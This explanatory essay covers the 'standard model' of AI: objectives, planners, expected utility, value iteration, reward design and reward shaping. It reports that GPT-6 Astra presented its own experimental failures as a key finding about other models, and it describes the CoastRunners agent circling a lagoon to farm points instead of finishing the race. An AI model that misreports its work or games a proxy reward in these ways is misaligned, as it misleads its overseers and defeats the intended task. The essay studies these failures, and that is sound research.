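# The standard model of AI: a given utility function, a planner, and where the division fails

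## An agent made of an objective and a planner

Much of artificial intelligence follows a design that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, calls the standard model. People write down an objective for a machine, usually a number to make as large or as small as possible, and the machine works out which behaviour best achieves it. Chess programs and the software that finds a driver's route home both fit this design. The design has become contentious because some researchers now hope to build machines whose objective is to give people what they want, and nobody has a formula for that.

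The design consists of an objective, which the agent has to maximise, and a planner, which turns that objective into behaviour.

### The parts and their notation

In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell describes an agent as an entity that perceives and acts. The word covers people, robots, companies and thermostats. Researchers often describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which divides time into steps. At each step the world is in some state *s*, and the agent takes an action *a*. The world then moves to a new state *s′* with transition probability T(*s*, *a*, *s′*). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

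A policy, π, is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state it might reach. A reward function, R, assigns a number to each step, depending on the state and the action. A discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and reduces later rewards, so that a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1.

A utility function assigns a number to a whole outcome or history rather than to a single step. The expected utility of a policy is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability under that policy. The two kinds of objective are closely related, since the discounted sum of the rewards along a history is itself a utility for that history. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, treats them as interchangeable in *What is ambitious value learning?*, provided both can depend on the history. In practice,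 the rewards in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns a policy by trial and error, usually depend only on states.

That leaves the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define it as a function, *p*, that takes a reward function and returns a policy:

p(R) = π

The best-known planner is the optimal one. It returns the policy with the highest expected value of

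R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The definition doesn't require a planner to plan well. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores later rewards. They are mainly interested in people, and a person's *p* has to include everything that affects how they act on what they want: skill, bias, forgetfulness and false beliefs.

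### A choice of cafés

Someone at home wants coffee, which has a utility of 10. Going to the near café has a utility of −1, and it is open with probability 0.5. Going to the far café has a utility of −3, and it is certainly open. There is time for only one trip.

A walk to the near café gives a utility of 10 − 1 = 9 if the café is open and −1 if it is locked, so the expected utility is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4. The far café gives 10 − 3 = 7 for certain, and staying at home gives 0, so the optimal planner returns the policy "go to the far café".

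If coffee has a value of *v*, the near café has an expected utility of 0.5*v* − 1 and the far one *v* − 3, so the longer walk is better only when *v* is above 4.

| Coffee is worth | Near café | Far café | Home | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 0 | go far |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | either café |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | go near |
| 1 | −0.5 | −2 | 0 | stay at home |

The planner is the same function in every row, and only its input differs. This design is convenient because an engineer can build one planner, give it many objectives, and get suitable behaviour for each.

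The reverse experiment holds the objective fixed and swaps the planner. On the first step, the near café gives a reward of −1, the far café −3 and the sofa 0. The greedy planner considers only this first reward, so it returns "stay at home" even if coffee is worth 1,000. An onlooker would see the same behaviour from an optimal planner for which coffee is worth 1.

Discounting can change the plan too. The coffee comes one step after the walk, so its value shrinks by a factor of γ while the penalty for walking does not. With γ at 0.9, the near café is worth 3.5 and the far one 6. With γ at 0.3, they are worth 0.5 and 0, so the agent chooses the near one, even though coffee is still worth 10. Russell lists the discount factor with the reward function among the things people give a reinforcement learning system, which makes it part of the objective.

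A policy is a rule for choosing actions, not just a destination, so it can depend on what the agent finds along the way. Suppose that if the near café is shut, the agent has time to walk on to the far one, which lowers utility by a further 3. The policy "try the near café, and if it is shut, go on" has an expected utility of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (10 − 1 − 3) = 7.5, compared with 7 for going straight to the far café. The objective has not changed. It sets how much coffee and walking are worth, while the opening hours and the map are facts about the world that the planner has to get right.

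### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

It is not obvious that a single number can capture everything an agent wants, or that the agent should maximise the probability-weighted average of that number. The usual justification is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s.

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the walk to the near café is one. The probabilities come from outside the theorem: von Neumann and Morgenstern took them to be objective chances, a reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* contrasts with degrees of belief. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* gives the usual list of four axioms, which in words come to this:

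- Completeness: faced with any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble between A and some third thing is at least as good as the same gamble with B in A's place, and the other way round.

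An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery just as the agent does.

*Preferences and Utility*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, proves the same result from six axioms. Every outcome is exactly as good to the agent as some gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble serves as the outcome's utility. Replacing each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble turns the lottery into a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome is then the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities, which is the expected utility. The agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

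The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must score 3/4. If Amsterdam scores 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must score 4. Both scales represent the same preferences, because the theorem fixes the relative distances between outcomes but not the zero point or the unit.

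Those distances matter to a planner when outcomes are uncertain. In the café example the outcomes are, from best to worst, coffee after a short walk (9), coffee after a long walk (7), home (0) and a locked door (−1). Lowering the 7 to 1 keeps the order the same, but the far café now scores 1 against the near café's 4, so the planner chooses the near café instead. Whoever supplies the objective therefore has to specify how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order.

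How much the theorem proves depends on how compelling the axioms are. A well-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays a little for each swap and ends up where it started, only poorer. Completeness is harder to defend. The textbook's argument for it is that an agent must act, and by acting it shows a preference, explicitly or not. But many philosophers hold that a rational agent need not be able to compare every pair of options, such as the encyclopedia's example of two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. The agent will still make some choice, but that choice may not express a judgement about which option is better.

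The theorem also puts no limits on what an agent wants. An agent whose utility function rewards hoarding paperclips can satisfy every axiom. The textbook's example is Chris, who has 29 dollars and wants a toy that costs 30, though a 20-dollar toy would also be nice. Chris would gladly bet 9 dollars against 1 on a coin toss. The bet loses 4 dollars on average, but it is rational because winning would buy the toy Chris really wants, and losing would still leave enough for the other one.

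The theorem also does not allow comparisons of utility between people. Two travellers can make the same choices among Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam, including choices between lotteries over them, even if one would love Cardiff and the other dislikes all three cities but dislikes Cardiff least. Adding their utilities together requires a further assumption. Nothing in the theorem shows that real people satisfy its axioms, and experiments give reason to doubt that they do.

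The standard model reverses the direction of von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument. They start from an agent whose preferences are already complete and consistent, and derive a utility function that describes those preferences. The agent need not contain or compute that function. An engineer building a machine starts with the utility function, and the machine's behaviour follows from it. The theorem gives the engineer a reason to think that a suitable function exists for any agent with consistent preferences, but it offers no way to find a particular person's function except by asking that person about an enormous number of lotteries.

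### Russell's standard model

Russell traces the design back to Aristotle, who wrote that "we deliberate not about ends, but about means". In the seventeenth century, the theologian and philosopher Antoine Arnauld accounted for uncertainty by proposing that people should maximise the expected value of the outcome. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli then replaced external measures of value, typically money, with an internal one that he called utility. Expected money alone can't explain why most people would take a million dollars over a coin toss for two million or nothing, since the two are worth the same on average. The mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort noticed that in games a rational player may have to act at random so that opponents can't guess the next move. Von Neumann and Morgenstern combined these ideas in their axioms.

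The founders of AI, in the 1940s and 1950s, needed a working definition of intelligence. Some tried to imitate human thinking. According to Russell, the idea that won was rationality, which holds that a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. He describes the resulting division of labour as "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest".

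Applying this line of thought to machines adds a problem. Aristotle's deliberator and the consumer in an economics textbook already have ends, but a machine has none until somebody writes them down. The earlier theories were about acting on one's own preferences, so they never had to explain how to get one agent's preferences into another.

Fields outside AI use the same structure. Control theorists, who design things like autopilots, minimise a cost function. Rohin Shah, summarising Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, adds that the cost is typically a deviation from some desired behaviour. Operations researchers maximise rewards. Statisticians minimise an expected loss, a measure of how wrong an estimate is likely to be. Economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups. Within AI, a search program receives a cost function and a test for reaching the goal, and finds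 the lowest-cost sequence of actions that passes the test. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function and a discount factor, and learns a policy. In each case, the discipline's methods optimise a quantity that comes from outside them.

A 2020 review of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, published under the same title on the blog Bayesian Investor, questioned how standard the model was. The reviewer could find no expert consensus promoting it and few people defending it against Russell's criticism.

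Shah replied that nearly all the algorithms AI researchers produce assume that some specification of the goal exists, even though the researchers do not claim that they can capture their goals in a function with certainty. Older methods such as search, constraint satisfaction and logic make this assumption, as does deep learning. According to Shah, nobody deliberately chose to work this way; it was simply how people did AI research. The one exception Shah knew of was human-robot interaction, a field that had grappled with objectives that are hard to write down.

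If Shah is right, as the list of fields above suggests, the lack of defenders is not reassuring, because the assumption is built into the inputs the algorithms require. A reinforcement learning algorithm cannot run until someone supplies R, and it runs equally well whether or not R was chosen carefully.

### Specification and optimisation

The standard model combines the belief that stating the objective is easy with the belief that finding the best policy for it is hard. Either belief could be false while the other is true.

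Shah calls the task of stating what is wanted the specification problem. Solving it means defining the behaviour we would want from an AI system, without having to compute it. A solution can be impractical, requiring infinite computing power or unlimited questions to a human, for example, as long as it picks out the right behaviour in principle. Once the objective is specified, optimisation is the task of finding a policy that does well by it with the time and computing power available.

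The two beliefs were reasonable for the problems on which AI was first developed. The aim of chess or of a delivery route can be stated in one sentence. Russell says the key issue in combinatorial search, the branch of AI behind both route-finding and the chess program Deep Blue, is exploring a vast space of possibilities efficiently. He argues that outside the laboratory we have very little chance of specifying objectives completely and correctly, so he proposes machines that remain uncertain about them.

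Many people who worried about advanced AI kept the two-part design and changed their minds only about which part was hard. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah recalled that an early piece of research was based on the idea that a superintelligent system would look like an expected utility maximiser. Only the utility function was then left to specify, so the job was to give the system the right one. Shah no longer believes this, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a body of alignment work that still assumes a reward or utility function can model human preferences well.

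The café example shows what happens when the planner works but the objective is wrong. Suppose coffee is really worth 1 to the person at home, but whoever set up the machine entered 10. The optimal planner maximizes the utility it was given by sending the person to the far café, for a true utility of −2. The greedy planner fails to get coffee and leaves them on the sofa, with a true utility of 0.

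## Why finding the best policy was taken to be the hard part

In the café example, someone took a pointless walk because one number was wrong. The first problems AI researchers worked on left little room for that mistake because their objectives were short. In chess, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and a program that maximises this score does what its designers want.

Finding the moves is much harder. In principle, a machine could follow every line of play to its end and work backwards to the best first move. Claude Shannon estimated how much work this would take in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2013) explains the calculation. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. A typical game has about 40 such pairs, which makes 1,000^40, or 10^120, possible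 games. The Chessprogramming wiki describes this as a conservative lower bound. Shannon put the number of positions much lower, at about 10^43, because many games pass through the same positions.

### Value iteration

A planner can exploit that overlap by working out the value of each position once, however many games lead to it. Value iteration, which the mathematician Richard Bellman published in the 1950s, does this for any Markov decision process. It keeps one number for each state, an estimate of the best discounted reward obtainable from there, and improves all the estimates in repeated sweeps. On each sweep, the new value of a state *s* is the largest that any action *a* can give in this formula:

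R(s, a) + γ × (the sum over next states s′ of T(s, a, s′) × the old value of s′)

Suppose a barista's espresso machine is either clean or dirty. Serving a round of coffees from a clean machine earns 10 and leaves it dirty with probability 0.5. Serving from a dirty machine earns 4 and leaves it dirty. Cleaning takes a whole round and earns nothing, but the next round starts with a clean machine. The discount factor is 0.9.

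All values start at 0, so the first sweep counts only immediate rewards, which are 10 for serving from a clean machine and 4 from a dirty one. On the second sweep, a clean machine is worth 10 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4) = 16.3. With a dirty machine, serving is worth 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6, while cleaning is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

| Sweep | Clean machine | Dirty: serve | Dirty: clean it | Best choice when dirty |
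|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 | serve |
| 2 | 16.3 | 7.6 | 9 | clean it |
| 3 | 21.4 | 12.1 | 14.7 | clean it |
| 4 | 26.2 | 17.2 | 19.2 | clean it |
| Limit | 69.0 | 59.9 | 62.1 | clean it |

The first sweep gives the greedy planner's answer, which is never to clean. The second gives the optimal policy, although the values are still far from their limits. Each sweep cuts the largest remaining error to at most 0.9 of its size, so 63 sweeps are enough to bring every value within 0.1 of its limit.

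### How the cost grows

With *n* states and *m* actions, a sweep takes about *n*²*m* multiplications. Doubling the number of states multiplies the work by a fixed factor, here four, and computer scientists call this kind of growth polynomial. When the agent can always see which state it is in, known algorithms find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the number of states.

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2^100 states, about 10^30. The backward method also works for chess, if it uses the lowest value on the opponent's turns. But a computer that updated a billion billion positions a second would need 10^25 seconds, more than twenty million times the age of the universe, for one sweep through the 10^43 positions that Shannon estimated for chess.

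Hidden information makes planning harder. If the barista can't see inside the machine, the best action depends on everything customers have said so far. With two possible remarks per round, 30 rounds produce over a billion histories, and a policy needs an action for each. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning under partial observation is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is finite and no larger than the number of states. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as anything else in the class, and most computer scientists believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it.

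Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that the problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every instance, whether some policy achieves more than a given value. Discounting makes this less of an obstacle in practice, because a planner can ignore rewards so distant that they hardly count and still come as close to the best value as required.

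These are worst-case results, and plenty of real problems are easier. Still, they gave researchers good reason to regard planning as the hard part.

### Tasks with the objective attached

The complexity results take the reward function R as part of the input, along with the states and the transition probabilities. They measure how hard it is to plan for a given R, so they cannot measure how hard it is to choose R.

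The most abstract work in the field also takes the utility function as given. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. It maximises a sum of rewards that it receives from outside. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace that sum with a utility function chosen by the user, partly because a "modular and user-specifiable utility function" might be useful for alignment. They prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function, and study how well a computer could approximate the values involved.

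Practical research also had ready-made objectives, such as the score in a game or the length of a route. Two teams could settle which of their chess programs was better by playing them against each other, without debating the objective. A new planner gave a researcher results to measure and publish, while a better statement of the objective would not have improved anyone's score. Concentrating on planners made sense for chess, but it gave the field a lot of practice at planning and very little at specifying objectives.

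### Machine-checked and hand-graded work

Mathematics shows how far optimisation can get when a machine can check the result. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can verify. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the newsletter Latent Space, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

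Astra took a revised version of the test, but the revision can hardly explain so large a rise. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems. That access gave GPT-5.4 Pro no visible advantage. It solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the ones Epoch had held back, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and people graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

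An earlier round in October used 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and planning research. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, one attempt per task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models failed all 11 tasks, partly because the researchers had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably on the first try.

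One explanation for the contrast is that good office work is hard to specify. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks requiring judgement. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic even after being given many examples of Epoch's house style, while a human designer made a simple chart.

Those tasks differ in many ways besides how easy they are to define, so a better test compares two qualities of the same piece of work. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had thirty experts grade solutions to ten problems for correctness, exposition and citation of earlier work. The systems did better on correctness, the quality with a clear definition. The best system, ProofCouncil, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, got nine problems right, but its exposition received a negative average score on a third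 of its answers. Astra by itself got seven right, but the experts judged the citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions.

Even a formal proof needs somebody to specify what it should prove. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but the statement also has to match the problem mathematicians had in mind. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, 42% of them with complete Lean certificates. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that comparing the formal statements with the original problems is a separate job. It is usually far less work than finding the proof.

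The other explanation is that the models lack ability, whatever the objective. In one of Epoch's research tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. Any researcher would recognize that as a mistake without needing a subtle standard of taste.

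Models also fail on tasks with a precise target. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked them to discover a training technique that would match the gains from a recent human-authored method the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of those gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, each requiring a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two within a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra brought its total to five, at a cost of over $220,000, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Finding a proof can be very expensive even when a reliable checker is available to confirm it.

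The strategy game Slay the Spire, which has a clear winning condition, fits this pattern. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. Mantell and Stewart report that at the hardest setting, the best model wins 20% of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

So the gap between Tier 4 and office work doesn't show that specification is now the only obstacle. First Proof is better evidence that specification is an obstacle, and the Erdős and training-technique results show that ability is another. The two are probably connected. Developers can train language models by trial and error on tasks that a machine can check, but this is much harder when the task is to make a graphic that looks right. Models may therefore lack the ability to produce qualities that nobody can define well.

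### When the objective makes planning harder

How an objective is written affects how hard it is to optimise. This fits poorly with the standard model, in which the objective is settled before planning starts.

Suppose a lock has 20 switches, each of which can be up or down. If a machine gets a reward of 1 for opening the lock and 0 otherwise, which researchers call a sparse reward, it can't tell whether it is getting closer. There are 2^20 combinations, so guessing at random takes about a million attempts on average. If the machine instead gets a point for every switch in the right position, it can flip the switches one at a time, keep each change that raises the score, and find the combination in at most 21 attempts.

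Sparse rewards also slow value iteration, though not as much. If the only reward lies at the end of a corridor 100 steps long, the value at the entrance stays at 0 until the hundredth sweep.

Designers therefore have a strong incentive to add intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping. This makes the machine's problem easier, but its objective is no longer quite the one they started with.

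Shannon had to make a similar change for chess, even though its objective is easy to state. A game is scored as a win, draw or loss only when it ends, which is too many moves ahead for any practical search to reach. Shannon's program would instead search a few moves ahead and rate the resulting positions with a formula, f(P). A queen counted for 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The king counted for 200, so that losing it outweighed everything else.

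f(P) is a proxy objective. A player who is a queen ahead usually wins, but a program that looks three moves ahead will take a queen offered as bait if the checkmate comes on move five. Its designer wants it to win, and could say so in one line. The planner can't search far enough to use that line, so for most of the game it maximises f(P) instead.

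## Writing the objective by hand

Chess players had agreed on rough values for the pieces long before Shannon put them into a formula. Few tasks have agreed values like these, so designers usually choose some numbers, train an agent on them, watch what it does, and adjust the numbers until the behaviour looks right.

Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Bradley Knox had earlier led a review of research on self-driving cars, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, in which every publication reported the same method. Knox's team also devised eight sanity checks for reward functions and found flaws in nearly all the functions they examined.

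One check on a reward function compares driving with leaving the car parked. Suppose the function gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 50 for a crash. A parked car scores 0. A car that crashes every 60 kilometres earns 60 points and loses 50 each time, so it ranks above the parked car, although nobody would allow it on the road.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

To see how well trial and error works, Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts a small task. An agent moves around a grid of 16 squares, with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The aim is to be fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward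 function, and tried to train the best agent they could.

More than half of the experts (53%) wrote a reward function whose best policy was not the one they intended. According to Booth and colleagues, this happened because the experts graded each situation by how good it looked, whereas the algorithm adds up the grades over time.

A reward that seems to rank an agent's states sensibly can still make never eating the best policy. Suppose a designer gives 1 for each step on which the agent is fed, 0.7 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 when it is both hungry and thirsty. If a 20-step round trip between water and food leaves the agent fed for 8 steps, hungry but not thirsty for 6, and both for 6, the trip earns 8 + 4.2 = 12.2. Standing by the water and drinking for 20 steps earns about 14.

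The experts had an exact statement of the aim, which most designers lack. They could have rewarded only the steps on which the agent was fed, but that reward is sparse, and many algorithms learn faster if drinking also earns a reward.

Most of the experts (68%) also overfitted their reward functions: the functions suited the algorithm and settings the experts had chosen but did worse than some alternative across a wider range. Booth and colleagues tested this on a larger scale with 5,196 reward functions for the same kind of task. When they changed the discount factor, the learning algorithm or its learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates), the old and new rankings of the functions were largely uncorrelated.

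In the standard model, an engineer can give the same objective to any good planner. But a reward function tuned by trial and error may not work with a different planner, because its numbers partly make up for the weaknesses of the learner it was tuned on. This is one reason some researchers treat a written reward as evidence about the goal rather than the goal itself.

### Reward shaping

Points for drinking are an example of reward shaping, which can go badly wrong. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, yet it scored about 20% more than human players.

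A simplified race shows how the points cause this. Finishing takes five moves and earns 5 points on the last one, and γ is 0.9. Racing is worth 5 × 0.9⁴ = 3.3, and circling forever is worth 0. If the boat also earns 1 point for hitting a target on every move, both on the course and in the lagoon, racing is worth 3.3 + 4.1 = 7.4 and circling is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that designers can avoid this by giving the bonus a particular form. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might estimate how much of the task is done. An agent that moves from *s* to *s′* then receives

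R(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By their theorem, the best policy for this shaped reward is also the best policy for R alone, whatever potential the designer picks.

In the race, the potential could be the number of targets between the start and the boat's current position. Moving from a potential of 2 to 3 earns a bonus of 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, and moving back from 3 to 2 brings a penalty of 1.2, so a boat that goes in circles loses whatever bonus it collects.

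The proof adds up the bonuses over a whole history:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Only the potential of the starting state remains, which the agent cannot change, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. If the task can end, the potential must be 0 once it is over.

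A good potential can replace most of the planning. In the espresso example, a clean machine is worth 69.0 in the long run and a dirty one 62.1. With those values as potentials, cleaning a dirty machine earns 0 + 0.9 × 69.0 − 62.1 = 0, and serving from it earns 4 + 0.9 × 62.1 − 62.1 = −2.2, so the greedy planner, which never cleaned before, now does. A designer who knew those values would already have solved the problem, but a rough guess at them can also speed up learning.

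Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that the form is necessary. Any other bonus that depends on the state, the action and the next state will change the best policy in some environment. Designers who add bonuses as they go rarely check for this, and Booth and colleagues describe such shaping as typically unsafe. Even the safe form only preserves the best policy for R, so if R is wrong, the agent still learns the wrong policy.

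### What a reward function can express

Designers might write better reward functions with more care, or there might be goals that no reward function captures. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Researchers call this the reward hypothesis.

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward Is Enough* (2021), arguing that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce perception, memory, language and the other abilities that make up intelligence. A squirrel that maximises food, for instance, has to recognise nuts and remember where it buried them. Their argument is about where abilities come from once a reward is in place, and it gives little reason to think that a suitable reward exists for whatever a person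 wants.

David Abel and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories. For each, they found tasks that have no matching reward function if the reward can depend only on the present state and action.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-state world small enough to check by hand. We can picture the states as a kitchen and a hall. A robot starts in either room with equal probability, and at each step it stays or changes rooms. The discount factor is 0.5. The reward is *a* for staying in the kitchen, *b* for going from kitchen to hall, *c* for going from hall to kitchen, and *d* for staying in the hall.

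| Policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen and stay there | 1.5a + 0.5c |
| Go to the hall and stay there | 1.5d + 0.5b |
| Stay in the starting room | a + d |
| Change rooms at every step | b + c |

Suppose the owner wants the robot to have one fixed base and doesn't mind which room it is. Both fixed-base policies should then score higher than the other two, which are staying in the starting room and changing rooms. No reward function can produce this ordering, because the average score of the fixed-base policies always equals three-quarters of the score for staying plus one-quarter of the score for changing rooms, and two higher scores can't average to the same number as two lower ones. Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible orderings of the four policies.

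A reward that depends on the robot's history still can't express this goal. For the kitchen base to beat staying in the starting room, moving from the hall to the kitchen must earn more reward than staying in the hall. For the hall base to beat staying in the starting room, moving from the kitchen to the hall must earn more than staying in the kitchen. The robot then earns the most by leaving whichever room it starts in, which gives it two bases. The owner cares about what the robot would have done from the other room, and no single history contains that information. In practice, the owner could pick a room.

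In 2023, Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions under which the reward hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories. A reward function and a discount factor can represent those preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and a fifth axiom about time. Under the fifth axiom, adding the same step before two prospects multiplies the difference in their values by a factor that doesn't depend on the prospects. This factor is the discount, and it may vary from one kind of step to another.

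Some ordinary goals fail these conditions, such as "arrive as early as possible, with at most a 1% chance of a collision". If a fast route has a 2% risk and a slow route has none, this rule selects the slow one. But if a coin toss will decide whether the trip happens, the overall risk of planning to take the fast route falls to 1%, so the rule selects the fast route. This switch violates the independence axiom, so no reward function represents the rule.

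### One wrong entry in four

For many tasks, a suitable reward function exists and the designer gets it almost right. The harm caused by a small error depends on the planner.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical machine in charge of a railway junction. Two trains are approaching, and a switch in front of each either lets it go straight or makes it turn. A needless turn slows a train. If both trains turn, they crash.

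| Train 1 | Train 2 | Value to people | Value in the machine's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight | straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| straight | turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| turns | straight | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| turns | turns (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Three of the four entries are correct, and a machine that maximises its objective crashes the trains.

A weaker machine does less damage. Cross and colleagues represent optimising power by a number *k*. In one of their examples, the machine starts with a probability for each state, multiplies it by e^(*k* × value), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With equal starting probabilities, the results for the junction are as follows.

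| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash | Expected value to people | The same, with the crash correctly rated 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.90 |

With the correct table, more power is always better for the passengers. With one wrong entry, it is always worse.

Cross and colleagues suppose that developers can test how often the machine's values differ from people's, and ask how strict the test must be to exclude a catastrophic objective, one that drives human value to its minimum as power grows. If people rate no state as perfect, the test has to exclude every error, since one wrong entry can put the worst state on top. A junction with 20 switches has over a million settings, so an objective could be right in 99.9999% of cases, rounded to that many digits, and still be catastrophic. If people do rate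 some states as perfect, a catastrophic objective also has to mark all of those down, so it needs more errors. (This holds if people assign at least three different values.)

In a continuous world, even a test that tolerates small differences fails. However strict the test is, it will pass some objective that matches people's values almost everywhere but has a narrow spike at the worst possible state.

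These theorems show that such objectives exist, which is much weaker than showing that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the spiked objective in their proof as "not particularly natural". Suppose someone copies the correct railway table but replaces one entry, picked at random, with a random number between 0 and 1. The crash ranks highest only if its entry is the one replaced and the new number exceeds 0.9, which has a 1 in 40 chance. There is a greater chance, 7 in 40, that the best entry drops below 0.7 and a train takes a needless turn.

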